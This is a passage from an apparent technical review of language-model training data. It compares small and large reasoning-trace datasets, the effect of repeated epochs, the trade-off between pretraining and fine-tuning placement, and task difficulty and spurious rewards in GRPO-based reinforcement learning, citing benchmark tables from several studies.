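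As in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, models trained for longer on larger datasets. Li and colleagues made ten passes over 1,000 examples and eight over 500,000, so the larger run processed 400 times as many examples, counting repeats. Under Guha and colleagues' settings, a run on 1,000 traces had about 73 updates, and one on 31,600 had over 1,200. Some of the gains may therefore come from longer training rather than new examples.

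### Different students, teachers and tests

The small-data and large-data projects differed in several ways besides size:

| Project | Student model | Teacher | Examples | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | mathematics, science |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | several models and people | 817 | mostly mathematics |
| OpenThoughts3 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | mathematics, code, science |
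| NaturalThoughts | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, and Qwen2.5, 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | up to 500,000 | science, general knowledge, mathematics |

All these student models had already been through instruction training, so the thousand examples in s1 added to a much larger body of post-training data rather than replacing it.

The small-data projects used much larger students, which may need fewer examples. When Li and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples added only 2.2 points on MATH500, compared with 9.7 for the smaller Llama, partly because the larger model already scored 86.3% with 1,000 examples and had less room to improve. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote longer answers but gained little or no accuracy from the 20,000 traces that had helped Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model so much.

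Which dataset looks better can also depend on whether a project tests mainly competition maths or science. Ten thousand OpenThoughts3 traces raised the smaller Llama model to 72.3% on MATH500, a maths test, and 33.9% on GPQA, a science test. The same number of randomly selected NaturalThoughts traces gave 61.3% and 37.6%.

The best results with small datasets also fell short of the best result with a large one. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, using only SFT, reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. LIMO reached 57.1%, and s1 reached 50.0% without the extra "Wait". The teacher models differed, so dataset size doesn't explain the whole gap. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a thousand examples could match DeepSeek's result.

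### More passes or more examples

In pretraining, a repeated token is worth at most as much as a fresh one, but this seems not to hold for SFT on long reasoning traces. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on random samples of Olmo 3's SFT data and gave each run the same number of updates. Each update used one example, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 examples or 32 passes over 1,600. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

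| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For Olmo 3, 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of one pass over 51,200. The small sets were random, so careful selection can't explain the difference. The learning rate was also the one that worked best for the single pass, which should have favoured that run. But repetition has limits, since the smallest model did best with 6,400 examples and lost most of its advantage with 400.

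Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict almost every token of its training traces. By then its predictions on held-out traces had become much worse, as happened with InstructGPT and LIMA. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that developers stop adding epochs once the model has memorised the training set, but they can't explain why memorising helps.

Part of the gain came from teaching the model to stop. The single-pass Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, while the model trained for 32 epochs finished 89%. An unfinished answer counts as wrong. On GPQA, the researchers also measured accuracy among finished answers alone:

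| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

By this measure, repetition hardly changed how well the model reasoned on GPQA. Each question has four options, so guessing at the end of every answer would score about 25%. But the single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case repetition did improve reasoning despite the similar percentages. Guessing can't explain the results on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999. Olmo's score on the 2024 problems rose from 17.7% after one epoch to 42.3% after 16, so the extra finished answers must often have been right.

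In a separate experiment with a larger model and different data, Ren and colleagues also found that repeating examples helped. Two runs each had 640 updates of 32 examples. The run that made eight passes over about 2,500 examples scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for the run that made one pass over about 20,000. Early in training, their models' answers became much longer and often less accurate, then got shorter as accuracy recovered. A single pass may therefore end while the answers are still too long, which fits the unfinished answers in the Olmo experiment.

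New examples still helped when each example got enough passes. In a third run, Ren and colleagues made eight passes over all 20,000 examples and reached 66.0%, the best result of the three. Eight times the data and compute, with larger batches, added about four points, while repetition had added almost 14 without extra compute.

The value of new examples also depended on the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write traces for the same maths problems and trained Olmo 3 for 16 epochs on each set. Going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

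These results complicate comparisons like LIMO's. Ye and colleagues made 15 passes over their 817 examples, so part of the apparent benefit of careful selection may come from repetition. A large dataset can also look worse than it is if the model sees each example only once. For a developer with few good traces, the evidence favours repeating them several times first, then adding more traces if the teacher model is strong.

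### What made a trace useful

Quality made a large difference in these experiments, but often through properties that developers don't check for. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, the source of the questions mattered most. Among 27 sources of code questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6, although the same teacher answered them all. Combining the best two sources gave 41.3, while combining the best 16 gave 36.4, so adding variety from weaker sources lowered the score.

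Selecting harder questions also helped. Choosing code questions that a language model rated as hard, or maths questions that a model answered at length, raised the average score by four to six points over random selection. Ye and colleagues got a similar result from three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Part of this gain may be due to the past problems' similarity to the test. But they also led to the best score on MATH500, even though the easier problems came from the same collection as MATH500.

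Trace length is a less reliable guide to choosing examples. Training on the longest traces beat training on random ones in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but in s1 it produced lower AIME scores than training on the selected mix. Li and colleagues also found that traces with more varied strategies beat random traces of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit.

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet in Guha and colleagues' experiments with maths questions, student models averaged 44.2 with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1 and only 30.6 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

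By contrast, removing wrong answers brought no clear benefit. For the maths data, Guha and colleagues compared 31,600 traces that a GPT model had approved with the same number chosen at random. Training on the approved traces gave an average score of 40.0, while training on the random ones gave 41.6. No filter in any subject improved results enough to justify the traces it removed, so OpenThoughts3 includes unchecked answers.

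Kopiczko and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct, then trained Olmo 3 on each set separately. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. On AIME 2025 it was about a point behind. They suggest that wrong answers come from harder problems, and that the student benefits from seeing difficult attempts.

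The larger test by Yu and colleagues drew both sets from the same 3,000 maths problems. A teacher model attempted each problem 16 times and produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong traces were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on the correct ones. When correct traces were scarce, adding wrong ones helped. A small model averaged 20.4% when trained on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when five times as many wrong traces were added.

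A trace with a wrong answer can still be mostly good reasoning, since one arithmetic slip can spoil the result. Yu and colleagues propose that student models learn habits, such as breaking a problem into steps and sustaining a long argument, more than facts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on traces with wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 points, nearly as much as the 23.3 points from correct traces, so it had not simply memorised the errors. Larger models also improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

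Ren and colleagues found that such habits can carry over from a very different task. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. When they trained it on real maths problems with only the teacher's final summary instead of a long chain of thought, it scored 17.0%. The Countdown traces barely improved the mathematics of a 20-billion-parameter model from another family, which had been weaker at the subject to begin with, although they raised its MMLU-Pro score from 34.3% to 47.5% and its coding benchmark score from 17.6% to 22.1%. A model may need to know enough mathematics already to use such habits there.

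The way a solution is written can matter for training even when its final answer is right. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 LIMO problems into five levels by organisation, explanation and self-checking. A model trained on the top level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the bottom level. It also wrote longer answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clarity from that of length.

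When a teacher model fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning traces that a model wrote with the answer in view with traces that it wrote without it. Although both sets contained only correct traces and the training method was the same, the traces written with the answer in view gave much worse results. The same happened with code, even though every program passed its tests. A model that knows the answer can write a plausible route to it without searching for one, so its trace may not show how to find an unknown answer.

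Judging all these datasets by final answers can also miss errors in the reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines a medical model's reasoning steps before and after training on a teacher's traces. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% before training to 37.5% after, excluding steps too uncertain to judge. The experiments with wrong-answer traces measured whether students reached the right result, so they could have missed such a decline. That may not matter for a maths competition, but a doctor who relies on the model's explanation could be misled even when the diagnosis is correct.

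## The same data tried at different stages

The reasoning projects in the previous section all added their data during SFT, and they differed in their models, teachers and tests as well as in the size of their datasets. A more direct test of the common view that later stages need less but better data is to move the same data between stages and keep the rest of training the same. If the view is right, a large, varied dataset should do best in pretraining, and a small, selected one should do best in SFT.

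### A varied set and a selected set

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran this test with four models of 8 billion parameters, pretraining each from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. One model trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with reasoned answers, from one or both of two datasets:

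- The diverse set has 336 billion tokens, 56% of them mathematics, 17% code and the rest science and general reasoning. The quality of its answers varies.
- The selected set is OpenThoughts3, the 1.2 million long traces described in the previous section.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million examples. The table gives each model's average scores after pretraining and after SFT on the selected set. The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

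| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Selected set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Diverse set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

In pretraining, the diverse set led to an average score 9 points higher than the selected set did, mostly because of mathematics. On MATH-500, for example, the scores were 68.4% with the diverse set and 40.0% with the selected set. Adding the selected set to the diverse one made no difference to the average at first, but the model trained on both was 4 points ahead after SFT. Akter and colleagues call this a latent benefit of high-quality data. It may also be an effect of repetition, since that model had already trained on the SFT examples during pretraining.

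To compare datasets for SFT, they fine-tuned the three models with reasoning data in their pretraining on each dataset and averaged the results:

| SFT data | Average | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set | 44.99 | 58.66 | 43.56 |
| Diverse set | 31.54 | 32.28 | 54.61 |
| Both | 31.21 | 30.91 | 56.41 |

Here fine-tuning on the selected set gave scores that were 13.5 points higher on average, but 11 points lower on instruction following. The paper's abstract reports a 15-point gain from quality, but no comparison of SFT datasets in its tables gives that figure. The closest match is a 15.1-point gap between models pretrained with and without reasoning data, all fine-tuned on the selected set, which measures the effect of pretraining rather than of better SFT data.

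At first sight, then, the results fit the common view well: variety won early and selection won late.

### What "small" and "high-quality" meant

The selected set had few examples but not few tokens, because its answers average over 10,000 tokens, compared with about 550 in the diverse set. The other figures in this table are estimates based on these lengths and the number of examples in each run.

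| | Selected set | Diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in pretraining | about 17 | less than one |
| Unique examples in SFT | 1.2 million | up to 4.8 million |
| Passes in SFT | about 4 | about 1 |
| Tokens trained on in SFT | about 48 billion | about 2.6 billion |

In SFT, the model trained on about 18 times as many tokens with the selected set as with the diverse one. Even counting each example once, the selected set had roughly 12 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion in the sample of the diverse set. The selected set's better result is therefore poor evidence that SFT needs less data, and better evidence that long chains of thought are more useful in SFT than short answers.

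A further experiment supports this reading. Akter and colleagues kept only the answers in the diverse set that were longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of it. Fine-tuning the model pretrained on the diverse set on these answers raised its average from 32.84 to 42.71. The selected set had raised it to 46.70, so filtering by length alone gave about 70% of the improvement, though the long answers were 75% mathematics, so the mix of subjects had also changed. Correctness is a less likely explanation for the selected set's advantage, because its makers included unchecked answers. More short answers didn't help. Doubling the amount of diverse fine-tuning data left the average at 33.0 and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5.

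The pretraining comparison was also uneven. The researchers had to repeat the selected set about 17 times to supply 200 billion tokens, which are worth about 130 billion fresh tokens by the repetition formula for pretraining. The diverse set supplied 200 billion without repeats. Pretraining used sequences of 8,192 tokens, which were too short for many of the selected traces. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) cites this study as the reason for putting long chains of thought into every phase of pretraining and midtraining. The model's developers had the same problem with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so they shortened the reasoning and kept the answer.

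The diverse set's better results in pretraining could thus come from its variety, its size, its shorter answers, or all three. The experiment provides good evidence for including a large amount of reasoning data in pretraining, but weaker evidence that variety matters more than quality at that stage.

### Whether more fine-tuning can catch up

Akter and colleagues also tested whether more SFT could make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Doubling the baseline model's SFT raised its average score to 34.01, still 3 points below the weakest of the other three models. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but the starting score it uses, 26.62, is an average over several SFT datasets. Compared with the baseline's score of 29.92 after ordinary SFT on the selected set, the gain was 4.1 points.

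Doubling the amount of SFT was not enough, but a much larger increase might be. By the estimates above, each of the other models trained on about 250 billion tokens of reasoning data over both stages, while the baseline with doubled SFT trained on fewer than 100 billion. Since the selected set has only 1.2 million examples, doubling presumably also meant eight passes over the same problems instead of four. A fairer test would give the baseline about five times its original amount of SFT, with new problems. Loopie's developers used far more SFT than that, but they didn't compare it with moving the same data into pretraining.

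Some of the gap may also come from unusable answers rather than weaker reasoning. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, the baseline scored 15.9% after SFT and the model pretrained on the selected set scored 8.5%. With scores this low, the models probably often failed to give a usable answer, as happened when Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 for a single epoch. Early practice with questions and answers could have helped the other models finish their answers properly.

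In the last stage, Akter and colleagues applied RL to the baseline and to the model pretrained on both datasets. The baseline then averaged 37.9 across eight benchmarks, and the model with reasoning data in its pretraining averaged 56.7, a lead of almost 19 points. On AIME 2024, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%. The lead on the same eight benchmarks had been 20.8 points before RL, so it shrank slightly, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every stage. The experiment does show that a large advantage from pretraining survived both SFT and RL.

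### A theory of small SFT sets and large RL sets

Why might extra SFT data do harm? Javanmard and colleagues offer a mathematical answer in their simplified setting, where a transformer sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must work out the weights that connect them. The inputs can vary in many directions, and each direction stands for something like a skill. Pretraining covers some directions well and others poorly. After SFT, the part of the model that turns examples into an estimate of the weights is

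V = −ηΩΦ⁺ − Γ₀⁻¹(I − ΦΦ⁺).

Ω and Φ contain the SFT data, Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ (the closest equivalent to dividing by Φ), η sets the size of each reasoning step, and −Γ₀⁻¹ is the value of V after pretraining. ΦΦ⁺ picks out the directions that the SFT data covers, and I − ΦΦ⁺ picks out the rest. The first term replaces what the model learned in pretraining with a new fit to the SFT data in the covered directions, while the second term keeps the pretrained weights in the others.

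The best SFT examples therefore lie in directions the pretrained model lacks, and these are also the hardest examples for it. If the SFT data also varies slightly in directions the model already handles well, fine-tuning replaces a good estimate from a huge corpus with a poor one from a few examples. Javanmard and colleagues call this interference.

The simulated problem had 400 directions, half of them underrepresented in pretraining. With more SFT prompts, the error first fell, then rose to a peak when there were about as many prompts as directions in the SFT data. With still more prompts it fell again, but under strong interference it never returned to its earlier low. The formula assumes that training continues until the model fits every SFT example exactly. Stopping earlier would overwrite less, so a real model might train on more data before its error rose.

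RL differs in the theory because training uses only the error in the final answer, after several reasoning steps. Each step multiplies the error in a given direction by some factor. Over eight steps, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the error to 0.4% of its original size, while a factor of 1.5 makes it about 26 times larger. In directions that pretraining covered well, the factor is small, so training is stable but slow because little error remains to learn from. In new directions the factor is large, and training can become unstable unless every update is tiny. RL therefore needs many updates on a large amount of data that is not too difficult for the pretrained model. Contrary to the common view, this last stage needs more data than the one before it, and easier data.

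The theory's setting is very different from real language-model training. The proofs cover a single layer of simplified attention with random numbers as inputs instead of text. In the theory's substitute for RL, the model is trained on the exact size and direction of the error in each final answer, while real RL usually provides only a pass or a fail. Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how directly their results apply.

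They tested a GPT-2 model with only 9.5 million parameters, training it for 100 steps in SFT but 12,000 in the RL substitute, so training length could partly explain the difference in how much data helped. The theory plausibly explains why the selected set hurt instruction following in the experiment by Akter and colleagues. But it can't predict how many examples are too many for a real model, and reasoning scores in the NaturalThoughts experiments were still rising at 500,000 examples.

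*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes another simplified model of all three stages. In it, SFT helps immediately, while RL makes little progress at first and then improves quickly. The final error after either stage is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so quadrupling that data halves the error. Later training therefore cannot overcome the limits of pretraining in this model, as Akter and colleagues concluded from their experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which covers pretraining runs of 200 million to 52 billion tokens, likewise reports that more pretraining gave models a better starting point for RL.

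### The same specialist data from the start

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, tests timing more cleanly. The researchers used three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, on chemistry, mathematical proofs and music notation. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained on general text alone, while others had one of the specialist datasets mixed in, making up as much as 5% of the tokens. At 5%, the specialist dataset appeared about 33 times. The researchers then gave both kinds of model SFT-style training on that same dataset until their predictions on held-out text stopped improving.

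Including the specialist data in pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning, lowered the final loss on held-out specialist text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but for music, the model given the data early needed only about 57% as much pretraining to match the best result of the model given it only in fine-tuning. For proofs, the model given the data early beat a model three times its size that was given it only in fine-tuning. Including the data early also reduced forgetting of general text.

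Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When a model trains on a specialist set alone, its predictions on new text get worse after about five passes. When the same examples make up a few percent of each pretraining batch, the general text around them makes them harder to memorise, so the model can benefit from many more passes. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a benefit from mixing general text back into fine-tuning, in a setting with 4 million specialist tokens and 4 billion tokens in total. In the DatologyAI experiments, fine-tuning with 10% general text also helped, but less than including the specialist data in pretraining.

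The advantage depended on having enough specialist data. With only 30 million tokens of music, early inclusion helped in short pretraining runs but could do harm in long ones, because the model saw the same pieces too often. Adding the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With 3 million tokens, even that caused too much overfitting. By the paper's own results, then, its advice to include specialist data as early as possible doesn't hold for very small datasets.

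Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied the starting point in smaller steps. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on mathematical web text and a smaller set of worked maths problems. Every run used the same number of tokens from the worked problems, 20% of the total, but introduced them at a different point in training. The table gives the loss on solutions to GSM8K problems, where lower is better.

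| Share of training before the worked problems start | Their share of the data afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.744 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.754 |
| 40% | 33% | 1.771 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.853 |
| 80% | 100% | 2.411 |

Starting early was best, but waiting until 40% of the way through training was only slightly worse. The loss rose sharply only when the worked problems had to fill half or all of each batch. Much of the harm may therefore come from training on one small source without other text, rather than from starting late. In a separate test, a model trained only on the worked problems, for up to 36 passes, reached a loss of 7.513, compared with 1.608 with 20% worked problems and 1.785 with none.

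These results seem to conflict with the earlier advice to save scarce, valuable text for midtraining. However, the experiments behind that advice mostly used a single pass over the valuable text and judged the base model, while Baek and colleagues repeated their data many times and judged the model after fine-tuning. Placing the data late gives it more influence if a developer can make only one pass over it, but the case for including some of it earlier is stronger when it will be used again in SFT anyway.

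*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by removing the separate stages. Its 600-million-parameter model, pretrained entirely on synthetic questions and answers, learned to follow instructions without SFT. Models of the same design pretrained on web pages or PDFs needed SFT to give valid multiple-choice answers, and even after SFT they scored 11 to 17 points lower. Because the models differed in their data as well as its timing, these results are weak evidence about timing alone. In a better-controlled comparison, removing the chains of thought from the synthetic data while keeping the number of tokens the same hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy, but lowered accuracy on open questions from 24.3% to 22.0%.

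### Worked solutions or RL tasks

The same problems can also be used with worked solutions in midtraining or as tasks in RL. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compared these uses by training 100-million-parameter models entirely on synthetic arithmetic stories. Because they generated every problem, they knew exactly what each model had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

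Pretraining covered problems that took 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used problems with 11 to 14 operations for midtraining, for RL, or for both, keeping the estimated compute equal. Using about 80% of the compute for midtraining and 20% for RL solved the most problems of that difficulty at the first attempt. On harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute for RL worked better. Midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems. The worked solutions in midtraining apparently taught the models methods that RL could then extend.

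Another of their experiments tested whether RL can make up for something missing from pretraining. Half of the 200,000 RL samples were problems set in a different context (a school instead of a zoo, for example). When that context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that context had only two. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1% threshold itself may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

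Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, tested whether worked solutions to logic puzzles need their own training stage. They used 510 million tokens of solutions and a 124-million-parameter model. In the staged version, the model trained on the solutions between pretraining and RL, while in the mixed version, the solutions were part of late pretraining and of RL. After the same number of RL updates, the best mixed models solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, including puzzles larger than any in training.

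Mixing also let the developers reuse the data more. Two to four passes over the solutions during pretraining gave the best results, while extending the separate stage beyond a certain point made the final model worse. The mixed models also kept their general abilities better. However, the staged approach gave higher accuracy at intermediate compute budgets, and Song and colleagues tried more mixed configurations than staged ones, which gave mixing more chances at the top score.

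Before RL, the best staged model had beaten every mixed one on the standard puzzles, so developers who choose data by testing the model straight after each stage could choose wrongly. The same risk exists earlier in training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan and colleagues gave models with nine different pretraining mixtures the same SFT and compared their accuracy before and after. The correlation averaged only 0.59 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 for those with 240 million. Some benchmarks, particularly those on science and common sense, predicted the later results well, while others barely predicted them.

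## Reinforcement learning: how many tasks, and which ones

How much a model learns from an RL task depends on how often it already succeeds at that task, so the number of tasks needed depends on both the tasks and the model.

### One step of GRPO

Most open reasoning models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. As in the earlier remainder problem, the verifier scores a group of G rollouts, often 8 or 16, and training compares each score r with the group's average m. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation s of the group's scores, which gives each rollout an advantage of A = (r − m) / s. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly about 20%.

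If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one of 16 succeeds, it has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update.

A group whose scores are all the same still teaches nothing. For a pass rate of p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
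|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |

Some variants of GRPO don't divide by s, which makes the average squared advantage proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. By that measure, a task the model solves half the time gives a signal about 25 times as strong as one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

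### Why the right difficulty keeps changing

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, only 15% of its groups of 16 rollouts will contain both successes and failures. That share rises to 81% if practice on other tasks raises the pass rate to 10%, and to nearly 100% at a pass rate of 50%. It falls back to 15% when the pass rate reaches 99%. A difficulty rating from before training therefore soon goes out of date, even though the task itself hasn't changed.

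Developers therefore filter tasks with the model they are about to train. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept only the problems where 1 to 15 were correct. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA measured the rewards on its tasks before training. The developers of Pistis, a model for text and images, filtered during training as well. They sampled 16 responses per task and dropped tasks with a pass rate above 90% (15 or 16 successes) (*Pistis Technical Report*, 2026).

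Filtering only once, before training, can throw away useful tasks. If a task's true pass rate is 1%, the model has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts in a filter, so the task would be removed even if the model could have learned from it later. Another approach is to keep such tasks and ignore groups of rollouts that provide no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in RL verifiers, describes a GRPO variant called DAPO that does this, though DAPO doesn't recover the compute spent on those rollouts.

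### A thousand well-chosen tasks

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, used a model's own progress to choose tasks. They ran RL on 8,523 competition maths problems with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and recorded the average score for each problem in every epoch. They then compared each problem's scores with the average for the whole set:

score = 1 − Σ(rₖ − aₖ)² / Σ(1 − aₖ)²

Here rₖ is the problem's average reward in epoch k, and aₖ is the average over all problems. A problem that follows the average exactly scores 1. A problem that the model always solves scores 0, because the two sums are then equal, and one that it never solves usually scores below 0. The researchers kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again on them.

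| Training tasks | Number | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Random selection | 1,389 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| LIMR selection | 1,389 | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| All | 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |

Training on the selected set worked about as well as training on the full one. Its lead on MATH500 was only seven problems out of 500, too few to show that it was better. The selection also didn't save any compute the first time, because it required a full run on all 8,523 problems.

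The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on the s1 and LIMO reasoning traces, and it averaged 38.0 and 45.7, respectively. They conclude that in a model of this size, RL makes better use of a small dataset than SFT. But this model can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, which puts long traces at a disadvantage.

### A single task

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained on a single task. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, filled each batch with 128 copies of the same problem, and sampled eight rollouts per copy. Training on one geometry problem raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave scores of 73.6% and 35.9%.

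Another problem, about the wind on a sail, worked nearly as well. Solving it comes down to finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. With a pass rate of 6%, around 50 of the 128 groups in the first batch would contain mixed scores, so the model had something to learn from.

Although the model trained on only the sail problem, it made about 1.4 million attempts (1,400 steps of 1,024 rollouts each) before it began to overfit. By the end of training, its reasoning on that problem had turned into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test questions remained normal.

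Test scores also kept improving long after the model had nearly mastered its one problem, possibly because some signal remains even at a pass rate of 99%, when about ten of the 128 groups still include a failure. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and so may cause such failures to continue. Without the bonus, the model improved little after about step 150.

Much of the improvement had little to do with the problem itself. The entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%. The researchers attribute much of the gain, whether from training on one problem or on 1,209, to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

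These results also raise doubts about what the LIMR comparison measured. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 16 random problems and reached 76.0% on MATH500, ten points more than the LIMR team got from 1,389 random problems with the same model. The two projects used different algorithms, problems and settings, and these differences apparently mattered more than having 87 times as many problems.

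*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects. It reports that training on a single synthetic problem combining several disciplines improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and worked better than training on larger datasets.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If one problem is enough, the reward may supply little information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The table gives the resulting gains on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, which started at 49.4%.

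| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they hardly helped Llama and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. One-example RL often failed on those models too. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 1.5 points on average from training on the sail problem, though training on 1,209 problems added only 2.3 points.

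Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. RL raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%, even with spurious rewards. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, so it explains less than half of the gain from random rewards.

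Random rewards should cancel out on average, so it is unclear why they would favour code or anything else. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to the clipping rule, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Training on noise may therefore strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes how much this explains, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

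Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that a Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rate was zero.

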